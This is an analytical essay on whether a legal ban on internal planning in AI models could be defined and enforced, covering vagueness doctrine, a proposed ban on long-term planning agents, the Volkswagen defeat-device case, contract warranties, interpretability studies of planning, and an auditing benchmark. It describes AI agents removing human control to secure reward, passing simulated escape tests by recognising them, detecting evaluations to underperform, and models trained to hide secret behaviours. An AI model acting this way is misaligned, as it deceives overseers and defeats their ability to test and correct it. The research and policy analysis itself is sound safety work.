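Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, from standards, whose content a court works out when it judges a particular case. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to settle the content before any case comes up. Standards usually cost more to apply, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the courts that judge them.

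The specimen clause reads like a short, simple rule, such as a speed limit, but it would operate as a standard. Its wording doesn't settle whether the ban covers the "accountant" case, DeltaNet or a written chain of thought, so a court would have to decide.

Whether a vague clause or a precise definition is cheaper depends on how many models the ban covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise definition costs $10 million in research and negotiation and then $200,000 per model to apply, while a vague clause costs nothing to draft but $1 million per model in disputes about its meaning. The precise definition becomes cheaper from the thirteenth model onwards. A ban on a handful of very large models might therefore work better as a standard, using the vague clause, while a ban on every trained network would have to be a rule, using the precise definition. The saving comes entirely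 from fewer disputes about meaning. Someone still has to examine the network, and a better definition may do little to reduce that cost.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard if they can easily work out how the rule applies to what they are about to do. Developers would struggle to do this with the specimen clause, even if its definition were perfect. A driver can check the speedometer, but a developer has to decide how to train a network before it exists, and the training plan doesn't reveal whether gradient descent will produce heuristics or search. The developer may not know after training either. A precise rule would therefore give developers little guidance, which removes much of the reason for putting effort into writing one.

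"Reasonable care" works because judges and jurors have driven cars and climbed stairs, and many decades of decided cases give insurers a fair idea of what a court will call careless. Jurors have no experience of networks comparing routes in their activations, so the court would depend on expert witnesses, and each side could hire one whose preferred definition supported its case. Precedents might eventually help, but a decision about one network would be a poor guide to the next, since two networks can give the same answers by different methods.

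### Fair notice

Another problem with a vague criminal law is that people can't obey it. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, quotes the classic American test from the Supreme Court's 1926 decision in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* A statute is invalid if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning" and disagree about how it applies. The case concerned an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Contractors paid many different rates, and nobody could say where a locality ended. The EU has a similar principle of legal certainty. Its Court of Justice, which Schuett also quotes, requires that people be able to "ascertain unequivocally" their rights and obligations.

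The specimen clause would probably fail the 1926 test if a legislature attached a prison sentence to it. Specialists disagree about whether a transformer that fits a line to the examples in its prompt is searching, so an engineer would have to guess which view a judge would accept.

A loosely worded ban is more likely to survive a court challenge if the penalty is only a fine. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows more vagueness in laws with civil penalties and in economic regulation, partly because a business can study the law beforehand and ask the agency what it means. The court added that a law is less likely to be unfair if it punishes only people who acted knowingly. A fairly loose definition could therefore survive if the regulator answered developers' questions in advance.

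In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the court said that a law is vague if nobody can tell what fact makes someone guilty, but not just because prosecutors will sometimes struggle to prove that fact. The original clause is vague in this sense, as the example of gradient descent on the prompt shows. The narrower definition at the end of the previous section, which requires the model to compare sequences of future actions, mostly raises only problems of proof, so judges would probably not strike it down for vagueness.

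Even a clear law can leave developers unable to find out whether they comply. Under some laws, a company can be guilty of selling contaminated food even if it didn't know about the contamination. Most people accept this because the company could have had the food tested. No equivalent test exists for internal planning in a large network, so punishing developers for violations they didn't know about would be much harder to defend.

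### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett's requirements for legal definitions go beyond fair notice. He derives six of them from EU and US law and good legislative practice, and uses them to argue that lawmakers shouldn't define a law's scope with the term "artificial intelligence", because every existing definition is too broad and too vague. Internal planning is a narrower concept, but the requirements apply equally to it.

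| Requirement | Specimen clause | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't include cases that need no regulation | Not met: covers heating controls that compare schedules | Not met: covers the same controls and the small maze network |
| Doesn't leave out cases that need it | Not met: allows skilful heuristics aimed at a wrong goal | Not met: also allows a model that looks two moves ahead |
| Precise | Not met | Mostly met, once someone lists the permitted ways to read activations |
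| Understandable without expert knowledge | Debatable: everyone knows the word "planning", but the ordinary meaning may mislead | Debatable: a layperson can follow the words but not apply them |
| Practicable with the information people usually have | Not met | Not met |
| Flexible enough to survive technical change | Met | Debatable: the number three and the word "activations" could both date |

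Better drafting helps least with the requirement of practicability. Schuett thinks that definitions based on a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), are practicable because the information is easy to obtain. The developer chose the approach and can name it. This reasoning doesn't extend to internal planning in a learned optimizer, because the planning arises through gradient descent and the developer may have no record of it. A ban on training by reinforcement learning would therefore be practicable, unlike a ban on learned planning.

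Breadth is easier to fix. Schuett recommends combining several elements, as in a law that covers only facial recognition that is used for law enforcement and relies on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). A planning ban could likewise cover only models above a certain size that act without human approval. This would exclude the heating controls and the maze network, so the court would not have to decide whether they plan.

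He also answers the "reasonable care" reply, arguing that vagueness comes in degrees and that leaving a term to the courts changes only who has to define it. He concedes that this is partly a matter of legal tradition, since common-law lawyers are used to definitions that judges build case by case. His answer is strong against a criminal ban, where someone would have to be prosecuted before the courts clarified the term for everyone else, but weaker against a civil regulation that lets a developer ask the regulator before acting.

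### Planning in existing law

Planning already appears in American law. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 defines artificial intelligence in five alternative ways, which Schuett reproduces. One covers systems that solve tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action", and another covers agents that achieve goals using a similar list of abilities. Congress wanted the definition for organizing defence research, so its exact boundaries mattered little. A system can also qualify without planning, which is only one item in each list.

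The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that autonomy concerns how the system interacts with its surroundings and doesn't depend on any particular technique or architecture. Objectives can be implicit, in which case one may deduce them from the system's behaviour. "Infers how" refers to the building phase, in which a developer uses techniques such as machine learning to derive the system. A regulator can therefore decide whether a system meets the definition mostly by looking at how developers built it.

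The Commission's treatment of search is less consistent. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques, but nine paragraphs later it gives a chess program that uses minimax as an example of a classical heuristic that falls outside the definition. Minimax is a clear case of search, since it plays out the possible moves and replies on the assumption that each side will choose what is best for it. An image classifier trained on labelled pictures falls inside the definition. The specimen clause is meant to cover the chess program and leave out the classifier. The two definitions disagree about the chess program even though a lawyer could have someone read every line of its code.

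The law firm Matheson, in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"*, complains that the guidelines don't provide the legal certainty businesses had hoped for. The Commission says that the guidelines aren't binding and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. The EU can tolerate this uncertainty because the definition only determines which systems the Act covers, and the Act imposes no further duties on most of them. The specimen clause, however, bans everything that meets its definition, so every borderline case is a possible breach.

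The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, lists "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among possible sources of serious risk, along with the ability to operate autonomously. Developers who sign must consider these capabilities when they identify risks, but don't have to remove them. Because the list concerns capabilities, it applies whether a model plans in its activations, in text or with an outside program. An assessor can work with a loose word like "strategising" because applying it leads only to more analysis. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, defines an AI model in nearly the same words as the EU Act. Its definition includes autonomy and inference but not planning, and the law selects the models it covers by training compute.

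### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

The published proposal most similar to the specimen clause is in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), by Michael Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another if it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Jakub Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast, read this definition to Cohen in an interview that September.

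Their argument begins with an advanced reinforcement learning system whose objective is to maximize its reward. When people can withhold that reward, the system can get more of it by removing their control over it, if it ever has the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues say that the same incentive arises for long-term planning agents in general. Testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) describes the dilemma of finding out whether a system might escape control without giving it the chance to do so. Cohen told Kraus that giving agents a simulated chance to escape might work for years on weaker ones, but would fail on the first agent that recognized the simulation and behaved well to pass.

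The important word in the definition is "designed". A developer who trains an agent with long-horizon reinforcement learning, which Cohen calls the central example, is deliberately making something that pursues distant goals, and the training records will show this. Nobody designed the maze path-finder to make plans, so a court could well decide that it isn't a long-term planning agent. The proposal is easier to enforce than the specimen clause because it depends on what the developer did, but for the same reason it can miss planners that training produces unintentionally.

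Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate humans. He grants that such a system might contain far more cognitive ability than its outputs show, but expects the outputs to stay about as competent as a human's. A supporter of the specimen clause would object that this assumes the hidden ability serves only the imitation. Hubinger and colleagues raised the question of whether it does. In the interview, Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that got their abilities from imitating text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so fewer of the leading systems would qualify for the exemption.

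The ban applies only above some level of capability, so an official needs a way to measure that level. Under the article's rule, quoted in a paper by Osogami, a researcher at IBM, systems count as dangerously capable if developers train them "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Cohen admitted to Kraus that counting computing operations was a crude boundary and that the ban would stop some harmless systems, but he thought it was too risky for regulators to wait for a better one. So even the people who most want to forbid planning agents don't propose inspecting a model's internals for plans.

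The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (Judgment Misguided, 2024) disputes the premise, arguing that reinforcement learning doesn't make a system want rewards. On this view, a reward only makes the response that led to it more likely next time, and a system trained this way could be just a set of responses of different strengths. This is a fair objection to inferring that a system seeks rewards because it was trained with them. The objection is weaker for an agent that meets the definition, because such an agent compares plans by how well they serve its goal.

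In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) would replace planning as the legal test with a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow $T$. The actions are observable and the developer defines the possible ones in advance, so enforcing the limit doesn't require reading activations or describing the state of the world. A model could still plan without restriction inside each step. The proposal's weakness is how it counts actions. Osogami assumes that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions, but an agent that may run code can use one action to start a program that runs for a month.

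### Volkswagen and the hidden switch

Legislators have banned an internal software function before. American emissions rules forbid "defeat devices" in cars and define them without mentioning any particular code. The definition starts with any element of the design that senses something such as speed or temperature and uses it to adjust the emission controls. Such an element is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective under conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. There are exceptions, for instance if the official test already covers those conditions or if the engine needs protection from damage. When manufacturers apply for approval, they must list every element that adjusts the controls in this way and explain why it isn't a defeat device.

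Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the laboratory emissions test. The software ran the emission controls properly during the test and turned them down on the road, so the cars passed. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, had a team at West Virginia University test three diesel cars on the road with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both met the limit in the laboratory. Regulators pressed the company for more than a year, while it offered technical excuses and a recall that didn't fix the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when the regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. Engineers then pleaded guilty and described what they had done, and in 2017 the company also pleaded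 guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Independent researchers later found the test-detection logic in the engine software.

The rule worked, though slowly, because it defined the forbidden function by a measurable effect. A regulator who knew nothing about the code could compare a car's emissions in the test and on the road. Internal planning has no comparable effect to measure. A regulator can compare how a model behaves in a test and in use, but a difference shows only that something changed, and a model that plans but behaves the same in both settings would show no difference.

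The comparison does help with a related problem. The Code of Practice's definition of "deception" includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", which is nearly a defeat device. A ban on that behaviour could closely follow the emissions rule, since there would be an effect to measure and the model could be tested under ordinary conditions. It would differ from the specimen clause, because a model could detect an evaluation through a trained reflex, without any planning.

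Disclosure rules like those for carmakers would only partly work for AI. A carmaker can list the elements that adjust its emission controls because its engineers and suppliers put them there. An AI developer can list its training methods, reward signals and test results, and a regulator could punish it for lying about any of them, but it can't list the functions that training produced in the weights. Questioning staff also has limits. Volkswagen's engineers could explain the switch because they had built it for a purpose, and their intentions and messages became evidence. At an AI company, there might be nobody who knows whether the model plans internally, so even honest testimony under oath might not settle the question.

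### Promises between companies

The constitutional rule against vague laws doesn't apply to private contracts, and contract law requires less precision. Under the American *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law, a contract's terms are certain enough if they give a basis for deciding whether a breach has occurred and for choosing a remedy. This is a milder form of step 1. The two companies need only a definition that they have agreed on and that a court can use, even if most experts don't accept it.

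In work on incomplete contracts beginning in the late 1980s, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore distinguished what the parties can observe from what a court can verify. An author and a publisher may both know that a manuscript is bad but be unable to prove it to a judge, so a contract that pays extra for "a good book" is hard to enforce. Internal planning is even harder to contract on, because the seller may not be able to observe it either. One response in this line of work is to write a contract that sets out who decides what happens next, rather than one that makes promises about unverifiable facts. For a model, the contract could give the buyer the right to switch it off and stop paying without giving a reason. This right requires no definition of planning, but the seller will charge for it.

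If the buyer insists on a promise, it will probably take the form of a warranty. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, and the seller is liable if the statement is false, even if the seller honestly believed it. An unqualified warranty that the model does no internal planning would make the seller liable for something it can't check, so sellers usually add the words "to the Seller's knowledge". The buyer then has to prove what the seller knew, and a seller that never looks inside its model won't know whether it plans. The usual fix is to add "after reasonable inquiry", and for planning the parties would do better to list the tests that count as inquiry.

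Software contracts often contain a similar-looking warranty that the product has no viruses, back doors or time bombs. Buyers can enforce it because malicious code normally has an author with a purpose and scanners recognize many known examples. Suppliers often limit the warranty to what an up-to-date scanner would find. A planning warranty can include the same limit, but no scanner has a catalogue of known planners, and a buyer cannot point to an author's purpose if the planning arose through gradient descent.

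A contract can give the buyer audit rights, and the Code of Practice offers a template for them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers who sign the Code must give independent evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and chains of thought. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail. A buyer could demand the same access without the exceptions. An audit clause would have been enough to catch Volkswagen, because the evidence was code and documents. But a buyer who receives all of a neural network's weights may still need someone to interpret them.

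The contract can name that person. Under expert determination, the parties refer a technical question to a specialist and agree in advance to accept the answer. Courts will seldom reopen it unless the expert answered the wrong question or acted dishonestly. This deals with the competing definitions, because "planning" then means whatever the expert finds under the agreed procedure. The finding could still be wrong, but the process may be good enough for a commercial dispute, as it is when two companies let an accountant fix the price of some shares.

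The contract can also fix damages in advance, because it would be very hard to prove how much a buyer loses when its model compares routes instead of following heuristics. Courts generally enforce such sums if they are proportionate to the interest they protect. But a sum that is proportionate between two companies is far too small for the harm that makes people want the ban. If a planning model seriously harmed outsiders, refunding the buyer's licence fee would not help them, and the damage could exceed everything the seller owns.

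What remains is the burden of proof. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that its version is more likely than not, which sounds achievable with an imperfect test. Suppose a test flags 80% of models that plan and 20% of models that don't, and that half of all similar models plan. A flagged model then plans with probability

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

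and the buyer wins. If only one in ten similar models plans, the same result gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

and the buyer loses. All of these figures are invented, and in a real case the parties would fight over each of them. Measuring a test's error rates takes a collection of models that are already known to plan or not to plan. Researchers can build small ones, but nobody has such a collection of large commercial models.

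Lawmakers can shift the burden of proof to the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market from December 2026, requires courts to presume that a product is defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as the court requires. A court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. Contracts can contain similar presumptions. But for internal planning, completely reversing the burden would require the developer to prove that its model never plans. No developer could do that for a large network, so the ban would in effect prohibit large networks.

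### Two redrafts

The statute below follows the structure of the emissions rule and uses the narrower definition of planning. "Covered model" would need its own definition, which could exclude small models and thermostats.

> 1. A developer must not supply a covered model that contains a planning function unless the developer has disclosed the function and the regulator has approved it.
> 2. A model contains a planning function if its activations represent two or more alternative sequences of at least three future actions, assign each a value based on its predicted result, and determine an output by those values.
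> 3. Before supplying a covered model, the developer must disclose how it trained the model and every test result relevant to paragraph 2.
> 4. If a test under the regulator's published protocol indicates a planning function, the court must presume that the model contains one unless the developer shows otherwise.
> 5. A breach carries a civil penalty. A developer that knowingly makes a false or incomplete disclosure commits a crime.

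The word "activations" resolves one of the original ambiguities by excluding written reasoning and outside programs from the ban. Only lying can be punished with prison, and courts have long experience with that concept.

The warranty uses the same definition of a planning function.

> The Seller warrants that (a) it did not train the Model with the aim of producing a planning function; (b) it has run the tests in Schedule 1 and given the Buyer the complete results; and (c) it knows of no planning function in the Model. For two years after delivery, the Buyer may have the Expert repeat those tests with full access to the Model's weights and activations, and the Expert's finding is final. If the Expert finds a planning function, the Seller must refund the previous twelve months' fees, even if it did not know of the function, and the Buyer may end the contract.

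The refund doesn't depend on fault, so the seller has less reason to avoid looking. If the seller knew and kept quiet, the buyer can also sue for its full losses.

| What happened | Specimen clause | Statute | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model to plan and concealed it | Claimant must still prove that the model plans | False disclosure, provable from training records | Breach of (a), provable from the same records |
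| The developer's own tests found planning and it withheld the results | Useful evidence, if the claimant can get it | Crime under paragraph 5 | Breach of (b) and (c) |
| A later test finds planning that nobody knew about | Arguable, with experts on both sides | Presumed breach, civil penalty | Refund and a right to leave |
| A later test is ambiguous | Claimant probably loses | Depends on what the protocol counts as an indication | The Expert decides |
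| The model plans in a way that no listed test detects | Breach that nobody can prove | Breach that nobody can prove | No remedy unless the seller knew or aimed for it |

The first two rows require evidence about people and documents, which courts handle well, and both redrafts do much better on those rows than the original. Step 1 is therefore right about a criminal ban but too strict about a civil statute or a contract, which can work without a description that sorts every case if it names a procedure for deciding them. Both redrafts rely on such a procedure but leave its contents blank, one in the regulator's protocol and the other in Schedule 1. Writing the procedure requires a test that can find a planning function in a network's activations.

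## Looking for planning inside a network

Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, is the obvious place to look for such a test. Researchers have recently found planning, or something close to it, in a puzzle-playing network, a chess network and several language models, mainly by using probes and causal interventions. Certifying compliance with the specimen clause would require using the same tools to show that a network does not plan.

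### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe reads a piece of information from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations, and labels each recording with the answer the probe should give. If the probe is meant to detect a plan, the label is what the network did later. For example, if a maze network turned left at the third fork, the researcher labels the recordings from before that fork "left". The researcher trains the probe on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. If the probe can predict later moves from early activations, those activations already contained information about the moves.

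Most probes are linear. A linear probe has a separate set of weights for each possible answer. For each answer, it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, then outputs the answer with the highest total. For example, if a network has two activations, $(2,\ 0.5)$, and the probe's weights are $(1, 0)$ for "right" and $(0, 3)$ for "down", the totals are 2 and 1.5, so the probe outputs "right".

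A successful probe doesn't prove that the network plans. The probe might have computed the answer itself from activations that merely copy the input. For example, the last word of a line of verse narrows down the next rhyme, so activations that only store this word will help a probe guess the rhyme. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and by training a comparison probe on the raw input. The network might also hold information that it never uses.

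A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. The researcher changes the activations while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the example, adding the weights for "down" changes the activations to $(2,\ 3.5)$ and the totals to 2 and 10.5, so the probe now reads "down". If the network then moves down, it was probably using this information. If it still moves right, the probe was reading something the network doesn't use. Activation patching is another form of intervention, in which the researcher copies in activations from a run on a different input.

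Interventions need controls too, because almost any large disturbance changes what a network does. They also can't replace probes entirely, since the researcher has to know which activations to change and in which direction.

### A network that plans its pushes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and no built-in planning procedure. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design with 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

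Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network would plan square by square. For each square, their probe predicts one of five outcomes: the next box to leave it will go up, down, left or right, or no box will ever leave it. One layer has 32 activations per square, so the probe needs only $5 \times 32 = 160$ weights. It did far better than a comparison probe that took the board itself as input. The predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. In some levels the network started with a promising route and replaced it after the route turned out to be blocked.

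They then tried to change the plan by adding the probe's weights to the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the network choose the long one. When the routes were for the player, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. When the routes were for a box, it worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The comparison with random changes makes the weaker results less impressive than they would look alone.

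Taufeeque and colleagues could read box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their results also show that a network may make little use of information that a probe can read from it. They scored probes with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect probe. A probe for the next box the player would push scored 74, but changing what it read had the predicted effect only 5.5% of the time. A probe for the direction of the boxes scored 86, and the intervention worked 49% of the time.

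*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces the planning procedure in the weights of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and classified 59 as carrying routes. Wiping the stored contents of those 59 reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and wiping a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

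The weights between channels extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A wall puts a negative number at the end of a route, and the same weights carry it back along the route, erasing the last few steps. If two routes remain, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same components in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

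This network would probably breach the redrafted statute, though a defence lawyer could dispute whether it assigns values to its routes. A route's strength doesn't measure its length. Short routes tend to win because they connect to the target sooner, and one could argue that this doesn't amount to assigning them values. But both sides would be arguing about a mechanism they can see. The paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer.

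Bush and colleagues also found planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an outer tree search. The network alone rates the moves in a position in a single pass, much like the chess imitator. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network considers future moves during that pass. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the same network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters.

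Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without looking ahead. They made an altered version of each puzzle and copied activations from the altered run into the original one, a single square and layer at a time. A network that doesn't look ahead should depend no more on the square where a later move will land than on any other. But replacing the activations on the landing square of the third move (the player's second, after the opponent's reply) had an effect about as large as lowering the probability the network gives the correct move from 50% to 13%. Most other squares had much smaller effects. The researchers also found components that carry information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

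This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but it doesn't show that the network compares lines. A prosecutor would need more evidence under the redrafted statute, which requires at least two alternatives. Bush and colleagues also point out that the study doesn't investigate planning more widely.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later paper on the same network, repeats the look-ahead experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solution the network seems to find partway through its computation and then lose. It tests whether look-ahead breaks down on these puzzles or something overrides it, and according to its subtitle, learned priors override it. So a network can look ahead and still play a move that doesn't depend on the look-ahead. Its play would then be a misleading guide to whether it looks ahead. This is also a problem for the statute, which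 covers only values that "determine an output".

### Rhymes and branches in language models

The best-known result for large language models is Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before writing the line. Anthropic has not published that model's size. The method requires training replacement components that are easier to interpret than the originals, which Ma and Rui say takes "effectively a second training run". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* notes that the resulting explanations hold only for the prompts the researchers studied, while an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

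Ma and Rui wanted a less demanding method, so they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. As a control, they also trained probes on ordinary text, where the probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes at the line break in the couplets did far better at predicting the rhyme, which comes eight tokens later on average. The models were therefore storing something specific to rhyme.

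The next step was to patch the activations at the line break from a first line ending in, say, "fear" into a run whose first line ended in "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because those two models keep referring back to the last word of the first line as they write. An inspector using both a probe and patching would have reported only Gemma-3-27B as a planner, rather than all three models, as with a probe alone.

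The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also concede that a patched-in rhyme might influence the model even if the model doesn't normally use that information.

The mutual-information method of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoids much of the manual work. They found that the planning horizon depends on the task. The models' activations held information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required it, but on text with mainly local structure the information was concentrated close to the next token. The models also kept some information about correct answers they didn't give. The method yields averages over many prompts, so an inspector can't use it to determine what happened on any one of them.

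The networks and the work behind the findings differ enormously.

| Network | Parameters | What the work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network (Bush and colleagues; *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*) | 1.29 million | A good guess about how the plan is stored, special test levels, and inspection of all 96 channels by hand |
| Leela Chess Zero (Jenner and colleagues) | About 109 million | Adapting the network to read a single position, selecting puzzles, and making an altered copy of each |
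| Qwen-3, largest model with the "accountant" finding (Hanna and Ameisen) | 14 billion | Existing replacement components, one high-end graphics processor and about 3 terabytes of disk space |
| Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | 27 billion | No extra training beyond small probes, but a task whose plan the researchers could guess in advance |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Not public | Replacement components trained for the model, and analysis prompt by prompt |

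Both the effort per parameter and the share of the network that anyone can explain fall steeply towards the bottom of the table. The Sokoban papers describe how a network builds, revises and carries out a whole plan, while the language-model papers describe how a model prepares one word.

### When a search finds nothing

If an intervention changes a network's behaviour as predicted and random interventions don't, that is strong evidence that the network holds a plan and uses it. Failing to find a plan is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't plan, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer, for the wrong kind of plan, or on inputs that don't require planning.

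In a revised version of their paper on the Sokoban network, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues report, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. A probe they had trained to find the value of each plan found nothing usable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, from members of the same team, then described two routes competing in that network until the stronger suppressed the weaker. The probe seems to have missed this because it was trained to find a separate number, whereas the network represents its preference through the strength of the route's own activations. Although the researchers were specialists studying a very small network they had trained themselves, and they marked the finding as uncertain, a certificate based on it would have been wrong.

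Ma and Rui found something similar when they looked for the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching heads one at a time had no measurable effect, so an inspector who tested each head separately would have cleared all of them. Patching the two or three most promising heads together also had no measurable effect, but patching five switched the rhyme in 46% of completions, and a more precise version of the experiment raised this to 57%.

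A newer study comes close to measuring how often investigators miss what is present in a network. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans. They withheld the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote, and divided its findings into 11 parts. Their best system recovered 75.8% of the parts on average. It did well at finding things to probe but worse at interventions, and it missed that the network plans from both ends. Two other systems recovered between 6% and 19%, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe early on and never corrected course. All the systems had a strong hint, because the question mentioned planning.

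### What a certificate of absence would need

Before concluding that a network doesn't plan because a method found no planning in it, an inspector needs to know the method's false-negative rate, the share of planners it misses. Measuring that rate requires a collection of networks known to plan, which a court would also need. The inspector should test these networks mixed in with others that don't plan, without knowing which are which.

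The collection has to be fairly large. If the method misses a share $m$ of planners, the chance that it catches all of $n$ test cases is

$$(1 - m)^n$$

A method that misses 26% of planners would still detect all ten known planners in a test about 5% of the time, so ten successes out of ten can't rule out a miss rate of a quarter at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 5% requires 59 successes out of 59. The Sokoban networks that researchers have examined closely would make up only a small part of a test set that large.

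The test cases also have to resemble the network under inspection. Gemma-3-27B has about 21,000 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, and it handles language instead of an 8-by-8 grid on which every plan can be drawn as arrows. Engineers could build larger reference networks that are known to plan by wiring in a search procedure. But an inspection method that works on those networks might miss search in a trained network, because training might produce it in a different part of the network.

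Finally, the inspector needs an account of what remains unexplained. Even in the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels have no label because the researchers couldn't see a pattern in them. The existing labels are also approximate. A simple formula based on the board and the future moves predicts the box-movement channels with an average correlation of 66%, which the researchers regard as a lower bound. These gaps matter little for showing that a network plans, but they matter a great deal for showing that it doesn't, because a planner could be in the part that nobody understands. Even if an inspector could explain 99.99% of the parameters of Gemma-3-27B, far more than anyone can today, the remaining 2.7 million would be about twice as many as the whole Sokoban network has. A planner that works on language would presumably need more parameters than one that pushes boxes, but nobody knows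 how many more.

### How often auditors find what someone has planted

Researchers have measured miss rates for hidden properties other than planning. In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to have a secret behaviour and another tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make up to ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was correct.

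The auditing agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had the target model continue raw text from a variety of openings supplied by a second model, and it did not require access to activations.

Tools that read or change activations did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the milder training in concealment, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training in concealment, they made the agent slightly worse. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training.

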